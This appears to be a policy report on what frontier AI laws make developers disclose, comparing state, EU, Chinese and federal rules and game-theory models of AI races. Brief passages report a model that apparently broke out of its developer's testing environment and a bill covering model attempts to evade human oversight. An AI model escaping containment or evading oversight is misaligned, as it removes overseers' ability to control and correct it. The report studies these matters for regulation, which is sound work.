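# What frontier AI laws make developers disclose: triggers, timing and precision

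## What frontier AI laws make developers report

Frontier AI laws require companies that train frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, to report on them either to the public or to a government office. Most of these laws identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union regulates such models under its AI Act. China requires companies to file public AI services with its internet regulator.

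Legislators wrote these rules for regulators and the public, but competitors also read what developers publish. What does a rival learn when a law makes a company report on its strongest model?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report each time they release a new frontier model. Every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA,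 an online archive of AI laws.

A rival learns about a particular model mostly on the day of its release, when it can also buy access and test the model itself. The release report must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The report need not include the amount of training computation or the date training began. Either would be lead information, meaning anything that lets one developer estimate how far ahead of or behind another it is. This matters because some formal models of technology races predict that developers cut back on safety when they know a rival's position, while in others, hiding it does harm.

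### Four choices in a disclosure rule

Anyone who drafts a reporting duty has to decide what triggers it, how soon the report is due, how precise the report must be and who receives it.

A trigger is the fact that creates a duty to report, and an event that triggers no duty may never become known outside the company. In California, the release of a model and a critical safety incident are both triggers, while summaries of internal risk are due on a set schedule. A model's capabilities can also be a trigger. A bill introduced in the US House in June 2026 would require a developer to report evidence that its model can speed up or automate AI research.

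Timing determines the reporting lag, the time between something becoming true at a developer and the recipient learning of it. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California. The lag can be much longer for periodic reports. According to a compliance guide in the National Law Review, New York's Department of Financial Services wants summaries of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. The department might therefore first read in late April about an assessment that a developer finished in early January.

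A developer can report a quantity at different levels of precision, as an exact figure, a band (a fixed range), a category or a description in words. California's incident form calls for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A threshold notification discloses only that a model or company has reached a set level. New York's registration duty works somewhat like a threshold notification, because only a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the legal compute threshold and whose group revenue exceeds $500 million has to register.

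Disclosure rules also differ in who receives the information. Public disclosure reaches everyone, including rivals. Confidential disclosure goes to an authority that must keep it secret, usually with exceptions. California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The office or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government after weighing trade secrets and security. From 2027, the office will also send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised, aggregated account of incidents each year. California developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, give their reasons and keep the full text for five years.

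A strict rule on one of these choices can make up for a loose rule on another. Rivals may learn less from an exact compute figure reported in confidence than from a vague sentence on the developer's website, as long as nobody leaks the figure. A precise number published after a year's delay may have lost most of its competitive value.

### Compute, internal use and deployment

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to repeatedly adjust a model's numerical parameters during training. It is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single calculation on decimal numbers). California and New York both set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A company with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach it.

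Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas capability is harder to measure and becomes apparent only afterwards. Both states count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training on selected examples or by reward), so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train a model it already has. These laws use compute mostly to determine who has to report, and it is a much smaller part of what developers report.

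Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Giving the model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation or development does not count. Internal use is the developer's use of the model in its own work, such as writing code, running experiments or helping to build the next model, whether or not it later releases the model.

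Under SB 53, a developer could use an unreleased model in its own research for six months without publishing a report on it. During that time, it would send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule it had specified in writing. Competitors can test a model once it is released but not before, so a rule that made internal use public would affect competition far more than one that required extra detail at release.

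### The regimes in December 2026

| Regime | Dates and status | Who must report | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | President Biden signed it in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Companies developing, or intending to develop, models above 10^26 operations; owners of very large computing clusters | The federal government, through the Department of Commerce |
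| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties began in August 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 | Providers of models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | The public; the Office of Emergency Services |
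| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same compute and revenue lines, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The public; an office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Governor Pritzker signed it in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Same scope as California and New York | The public; the state; independent auditors |
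| China's filing rules | In force, with algorithm filing since 2022 and generative AI rules since August 2023 | Providers of public services able to sway public opinion; no compute line | The Cyberspace Administration of China |

Dunne (2026) describes the three state laws as a coordinated set with shared scope and definitions, in which California covers transparency, New York combines incident reports with an oversight office, and Illinois adds the audit. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, likewise treat the overlap between the New York and California laws as more important than the differences. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts among the signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks. Connecticut took a narrower approach, with internal risk-reporting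 channels and whistleblower protections.

Under New York's RAISE Act, every frontier developer must provide a basic release report and incident reports, according to the National Law Review guide. Only large developers must also publish a framework, register and provide internal-use summaries. A small company that trains one very large model would still have 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers, a payments news site, describes the act more narrowly, as a law for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

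Executive Order 14110 required developers to disclose more about their plans than any of the state laws does. Under Section 4.2, companies had to tell the government about ongoing and planned training of the largest models, who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters), and the results of safety tests. They also had to report the location and total computing power of large computing clusters. Together, this information would roughly show which companies were ahead, and they were to give it only to the government. The EU rule also applies early, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will meet it.

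### Federal law in the United States

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) still described the states on 2 December as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. Existing federal arrangements are voluntary.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, according to PPC Land. Newsday reported that developers may choose whether to take part. The administration kept the framework behind the order confidential, and on 9 September the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies wrote to the President, urging him to publish it. Their complaint was about the review procedure, which a government can publish without revealing anything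 about a particular model.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes it as one of the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards.

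Several bills would create binding duties. The narrowest is the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce as the first committee to receive the bill. Under the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers to cover, and a developer would have to report a listed event within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that it had occurred.

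"Incident" is a loose name for what the bill lists, which includes attempts by a model to evade human oversight and the theft of model weights, but also dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities that have harmed nobody yet. A developer would also have to report evidence that a model, unprompted, had shown it could materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer saw serious implications for national security or public safety. This may be the most valuable information a rival could get about a developer's lead. The bill would exempt the reports from federal and state disclosure laws and bar governments from using them to regulate the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. A fairly large group would still learn of the reports, because the Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each one within 30 days and could share the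 contents with other agencies.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has more support and a wider reach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would apply to developers training models with more than 10^26 operations. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Trahan's office, lists model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, tiered by developer size. Developers would send incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to Capitol Releases.

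As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would instead set minimum requirements and let states keep stricter laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

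Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the gravest kinds. The bill builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June, which would apply above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in state laws (Quartz, 2026). The bill would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Safety advocates objected more strongly, and Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October in *Anthropic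 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft.

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers under a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in frontier safety but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Until Congress passes such a law, the binding American rules are state laws.

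### What the reports are for

The stated purposes are mostly to provide evidence and warning. In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature wrote that developers' voluntary reports were too inconsistent to protect the public, and that the government needs prompt notice of critical incidents to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. Moran gave a similar reason for his bill, saying that the government should have the information to act quickly when something goes wrong with a highly capable system (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). In its framework, Anthropic (2026) presents transparency as a record for governments, evaluators and the public, but concedes that transparency alone is not enough.

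*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind SB 53. Policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act early on AI, or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 tries to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Developers, who hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check the claims. Since the work on the report, one contributor has joined the California office that receives developers' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

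Nobody in this debate names informing competitors as a goal. California's Legislature comes closest, writing in its findings that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", but it did not explain what it meant by competition. It may have meant that customers could compare developers on safety. Little in the required reports would help one developer measure another's technical lead.

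If rivals learn from these reports as a side effect, drafters can check whether each item must reach rivals to serve its purpose. Most items probably don't need to. A regulator can judge whether a company has managed its internal risks without competitors reading the assessment. The public has a stronger claim to see the safety framework, because it commits the developer to conduct that outsiders can check, and it need not reveal how far along any model is.

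Incident warnings are harder, because other developers may need them. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it, Representative Erin Houchin pointed to a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said that such an incident should not be kept private. If the model escaped through a flaw in software that other laboratories also use, hearing about it quickly would make those laboratories safer. They would need a description of the flaw much more than the model's size, the date its training began or its scores on capability tests.

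## What race models say about knowing a rival's position

Since 2013, researchers have used game theory to study whether a technology race becomes more dangerous when developers can work out how far ahead or behind they are. Their answers differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how likely a small lead is to win the race and whether rivals can react to what they learn.

### A race between capability and precaution

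*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets up the model that much of the later work extends or disputes. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

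A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival wins instead. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The range µ determines how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so if µ is 2, a strong team can be too far ahead for a reckless one to catch. If µ is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions can beat any team that keeps them.

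Armstrong and his co-authors consider three assumptions about what the teams know. For each one, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

In the **no-information** case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then it runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(e × n). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

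With private information, each team knows only its own capability, x. In equilibrium it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams cut safety the most because they can win only by taking risks.

With public information, every team knows every team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team must lower its own safety to s − Δ to draw level, and s − Δ is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, and overtaking is worthwhile only if s is higher than that. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/e (or 1, if that is lower) without being overtaken, which is almost zero when the second team is right behind.

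With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. Under private information, each team knows only its own capability and sets its safety at half that value. The stronger team wins, with an average capability of 4/3, so the risk is 33 percent. Under public information, both teams know both capabilities, and the winner's safety equals its lead. The lead exceeds 1 in a quarter of races, making the winner perfectly safe, but the danger in close races brings the overall risk to 42 percent.

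When enmity and the range are both 0.5, the teams mind losing less, but skill counts for little. Under private information, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only a third, and the risk is 78 percent. Public information is safer in this case, lowering the risk to 67 percent, because the winner can choose a higher safety level when it sees a real gap. The table adds two more cases computed from the same formulas.

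| Teams | Enmity | Capability range | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Even at low enmity, public information can be riskier than private information. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, it becomes riskier once the range passes about 1.67. Armstrong and colleagues explain that under private information, a reckless winner appears only when every team is weak, which quickly becomes very unlikely as the range grows. A reckless winner under public information needs only one close rival, and the chance of that falls much more slowly.

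Moving from two teams to five raises the risk by at least 25 percentage points whatever the teams know, and the difference in risk between private and public information shrinks from about eight points to less than one. If frontier AI development resembles the five-team case, a disclosure rule has little effect on the race.

The model's safest condition is one in which teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, but a law can't produce that ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues thought the real situation was close to this in 2013, when researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now test their models constantly, and SB 53 requires the larger ones to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The useful comparison for someone drafting a rule is therefore between private and public information.

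### Adding luck to the race

In that model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption. The draft, which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published in revised form in 2024, concerns two states racing for a dangerous military technology and gives advanced AI as one example.

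They keep the definition of performance as capability minus safety and make the winner partly a matter of luck. If the two states' performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)). The number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a performance lead improves a state's chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the results match those of *Racing to the Precipice*. At m = 1, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 52.5 percent of the time. At m = 6, it wins about 65 percent of the time with the same lead and about 95 percent with a lead of 0.5.

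For two evenly matched rivals, the temptation to cut safety therefore depends heavily on m. At m = 1, a state that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by two or three percentage points and the chance that its victory ends in disaster by ten. That is a poor trade even for a state that considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. At m = 6, the same cut raises its chance of winning by about 15 points, which is enough to tempt a hostile state that still has most of its precautions in place.

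Learning a rival's position then has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, since the laggard sees little hope of winning and the leader sees little threat. States that discover they are close cut safety sharply to get in front. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, private information is riskier than public information up to m = 6, and public information is riskier beyond that. As in the earlier model, private information is never safer than complete ignorance.

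The ranking changes because more luck reduces the danger faster under public information than under private information. Under public information, most of the danger comes from near-ties, where a small cut in safety does the most to change who wins. When luck plays a larger part, the same cut changes the odds much less, and both sides quickly restore their precautions. Under private information, the danger comes from weak states that expect to be behind, and a little more luck barely changes what they do.

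The historical examples in the draft by Emery-Xu and colleagues are suggestive at best. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race that public information might have calmed. They cite Sputnik as a case where information had the opposite effect. Its launch in October 1957 showed that the Soviet satellite programme was further ahead than Washington had assumed, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American project that had been running late. South Africa assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race.

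These episodes mostly show states speeding up or slowing down. They contain much less evidence about whether anyone cut safety as a result, as the model predicts. The missile case also involved a false boast that nobody could check, so a drafter could conclude from it that verified disclosure is better than rumour without accepting any claim about decisiveness.

In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager wrote that there is no information hazard "unless the race is highly decisive". They noted that leading AI laboratories were publishing their capability results and still investing heavily in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model would predict. They tentatively recommended openness in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and warned readers against relying too much on any single model, including theirs. Their model also allowed the losing side to cause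 accidents, which made the race more dangerous overall because each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

### When developers can see each other stop

In both models, each side picks its safety level once. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia published two papers in 2026 in which firms act over time and respond to what they see.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology at the same fixed speed. Each firm chooses when to stop and can stop only once. Until both have stopped, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk per unit of time is greater the more advanced the leading firm's technology is. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's.

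If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium goes beyond the point at which a firm would want to stop even if it believed that its rival would go no further. At that point, the proportional gain in profit from continuing no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stops first is hurt both by the rival's continued profits and by the risk of disaster from the rival's continued progress. Racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium if the news travels slowly enough. When it travels quickly, the firms overshoot the limit by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the delay.

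If the discount rate of 0.1 in the numerical example is annual, a joint stop is worth 10 years of current profits and racing forever is worth about 1.2. That difference is large enough that endless racing is not an equilibrium even when the news takes almost 15 years on average to arrive. If both firms are certain that the other is rational, a quarterly report would be more than fast enough.

Distrust changes the results. Suppose that each firm fears that its rival may be of a type that never stops under any circumstances. At odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational, or about an 8 percent chance, faster news first does harm and then good:

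- When the average delay is longer than about 28 months, both rational firms can stop at once on an agreed date. Racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- With delays between about 28 months and 7 months, racing forever is the only equilibrium.
- When the delay is shorter than about 7 months, stopping becomes possible again, and it is worthwhile for a firm to stop first.

Faster news about a rival does harm at first because it makes waiting less dangerous. A firm that has agreed to stop on a certain date can instead keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If confirmation takes years, waiting means years of danger. If it takes one year, the firm may prefer to wait, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Only when news is faster still can a firm stop alone and expect a rational rival to follow before much damage is done.

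The durations in that list are illustrative. The example makes the extreme assumption that disaster would come after one year of racing on average, and its rates convert to months only if the discount rate is annual. The harmful effect also appears only when a firm's distrust of its rival falls within a narrow range. With the same parameters, the paper's formulas imply that faster news never rules out stopping when a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational above about 12 percent, and that below about 7 percent there is no early stopping to rule out. Drafters should know about the effect, but it is a weak reason to slow down reporting.

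### Hidden progress and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down, pause and resume development. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutional readiness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Pacing means developing at speed g along the threshold, which carries no risk.

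Whether firms pace depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them. If the danger, expressed as an effective hazard, is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing forever from a level start is not an equilibrium, because both firms would do better by racing together. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing flat out is not an equilibrium, because a firm would slow down even if its rival never did. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Firms there prefer the pacing outcome, but neither can reach it by slowing down alone.

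Disclosure matters in the middle region. Suppose that each firm deploys a model only after a lag L, and that its rival cannot see the model's capability until then. If two firms are pacing and one secretly switches to full speed, its rival notices only after L has passed. By then the cheating firm has a lead of L × (1 − g), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. The rival can start racing too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are now at full speed. With a six-month lag, the lead is worth three months of full-speed development if g is one half, and about 18 days if g is nine-tenths.

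The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the danger. Fudenberg and Koh give a general formula, which simplifies if the hazard is the same at any distance beyond the threshold. With the profit and discount figures from one of their illustrations (α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and g = 0.5), the longest workable lag is zero at a hazard of 0.5, about 0.2 time units at 0.7 and about 0.6 at 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing survives any lag. The time units do not correspond to months or years, so these figures show only how steeply the longest workable lag rises with the hazard.

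In one race model, firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator, an outside body that follows a developer's work from the inside. The confidential summaries of risk from internal use that SB 53 requires would not shorten the model's information lag, because the rival would not see them. The Office of Emergency Services would have to pass on some information for the rival to respond, though a yes-or-no signal that a developer had exceeded an agreed pace might be enough.

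The race model probably understates what a developer can gain from secrecy. In it, hidden capability earns no profit and causes no danger until deployment. A real developer can use an unreleased AI model to write code and run experiments for the next one, so its hidden lead could grow faster than L × (1 − g). Internal use could also cause harm before any rival has seen the model.

### Why the models disagree

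In the two static models, chance sets each side's capability before anyone acts, and each side then makes a single decision about safety. Learning a rival's position can only make cutting corners more or less tempting. Nobody can reward a rival for restraint or punish it for racing, because the game is over by the time anyone sees what the others did. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* that such a race raises no questions of observation or coordination over time.

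In the dynamic models, firms build a lead through their conduct. Secrecy protects a firm that breaks an understanding to keep to a slower pace. Disclosure exposes the firm early enough for its rival to respond, and the threat of that response keeps both firms at the slower pace.

Each group of models therefore excludes the other's main effect by assumption. The lag analysis in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* begins with both firms level and already pacing, so it can't show what happens when two racers discover that they are level. In *Racing to the Precipice* no team can pace, so the model can't show that publicity helps pacing. The effect of a close rival also differs, because in *Racing to the Precipice* a leader with a close second drops its precautions. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria, if safety is not too far behind, the leader pauses to let the follower catch up, and then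 both pace together.

Real disclosures rarely separate a company's position from its conduct. A notice that a company has begun a very large training run shows that it is pressing ahead, which a pacing rival needs to know. It also hints at how strong the company's next model will be, which could alarm a racing rival. None of these race models includes a report that gives capability only as a range. Economists who study contests treat when to reveal the standings as a separate problem.

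### An experiment with people

There is very little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants through the online research platform Prolific and analysed 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other company.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in each round, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a player who won or tied could then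 suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players with a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those with a maximum of 60 percent. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

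The researchers then explored the 2,888 choices players made from the second round onwards and found that the opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's choice. When a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

The evidence about position, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these patterns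 are associations and don't isolate cause and effect.

Players always saw their own and their opponent's progress, past moves and accumulated risk. The experiment doesn't test the effect of disclosure because it had no comparison group that couldn't see the opponent's information. It still gives modest support to the dynamic models' assumption that people respond to what a rival does. It is also consistent with a concern found throughout this work, that one company's visible risk-taking encourages others to take risks.

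Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game, in some cases with up to five companies. The models often remembered the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and they differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind. Simulated companies like these can't yet replace the missing experiment.

### Company policies that depend on a lead

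Some developers' own safety rules already take rivals into account. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

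To apply this policy, Anthropic would have to estimate its lead, using whatever rivals disclose. The effect would probably resemble the one Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. Anthropic would have less reason to pause if a report showed a competitor close behind, and more reason if it showed a wide gap. If rivals disclosed nothing, Anthropic would have to guess, and a commercially cautious guess would probably be that its lead was small.

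In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This clause depends on what safeguards a rival's model has. If a rival publishes a convincing account of its safeguards, OpenAI loses its grounds for loosening its own, and the rival need not disclose anything about its training compute or next model. This is a good argument for requiring public detail about safeguards even where a law keeps information about a developer's lead confidential.

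### What a rule-writer has to judge

Whether a law should make developers' positions public depends on several difficult judgements about the race, including how decisive a small lead is. If a small lead only slightly improves the chance of winning, publishing positions does no harm in these models and may calm the race. If a small lead almost settles the race, confidentiality is safer, at least between hostile rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people who expect rapid progress, or who are sure of the main technical facts, probably believe that the race is decisive. A developer whose models speed up its own research might well believe this. Evidence of automated AI research, which the House bill on incident reporting would cover, is therefore a strong candidate for confidential treatment.

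Enmity varies between pairs of rivals, so the effect of a public report may depend on who reads it. Two American companies with similar views about safety may each lose only money if the other wins. A government that fears domination by a foreign power stands to lose far more, and it can read the same report. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, and lower enmity reduces risk in every version of their model.

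The drafter also has to decide whether anyone is trying to pace. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both indicated that they would favour slowing down if all their competitors did. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September Amodei called publicly for pacing the frontier, and the heads of several other American AI firms supported him. If those statements lead to an agreement, the companies will need timely news of each other's internal progress, and a rule that keeps all of it secret would make cheating easier. Without one, the news would reach companies that are racing, and the case for sharing it would depend on how decisive and how hostile the race is.

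## Choosing what triggers a report

The choice of trigger limits what a rival can learn from a disclosure rule. Most frontier AI laws base the trigger on training compute. California and New York also use revenue, and California leaves large developers to define dangerous capabilities themselves.

### The thresholds and their wording

The revoked Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) had three technical triggers, two of which were based on the computation used to train a model. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. Biological models are usually far smaller than language models, so the general threshold would have missed nearly all of them.

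The third trigger was a computing cluster. Its owner had to report it if the machines sat in one data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed a cluster reaches 10^26 operations in under 12 days. A report would have shown what the owner could train, even if the owner had not yet trained anything.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule that would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers training large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Because the provider would file the report, a developer couldn't avoid it by choosing a favourable way to count its own compute.

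According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the EU AI Act as of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model is general-purpose at all.

California and New York share their main definitions. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. Because intention counts, the duties can begin on the first day of training. If a wealthy newcomer published its first safety framework because the law now required one, its rivals could infer that it had started a very large training run. They could not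 infer this from OpenAI's or Anthropic's frameworks, because both companies published theirs before any law required them.

The $500 million threshold for large developers counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. Revenue has little to do with danger. A start-up with billions in investment but few customers could train a model above 10^26 operations and avoid the heavier duties. A private company that has to register as a large developer in New York also reveals that it and its affiliates have passed $500 million in revenue.

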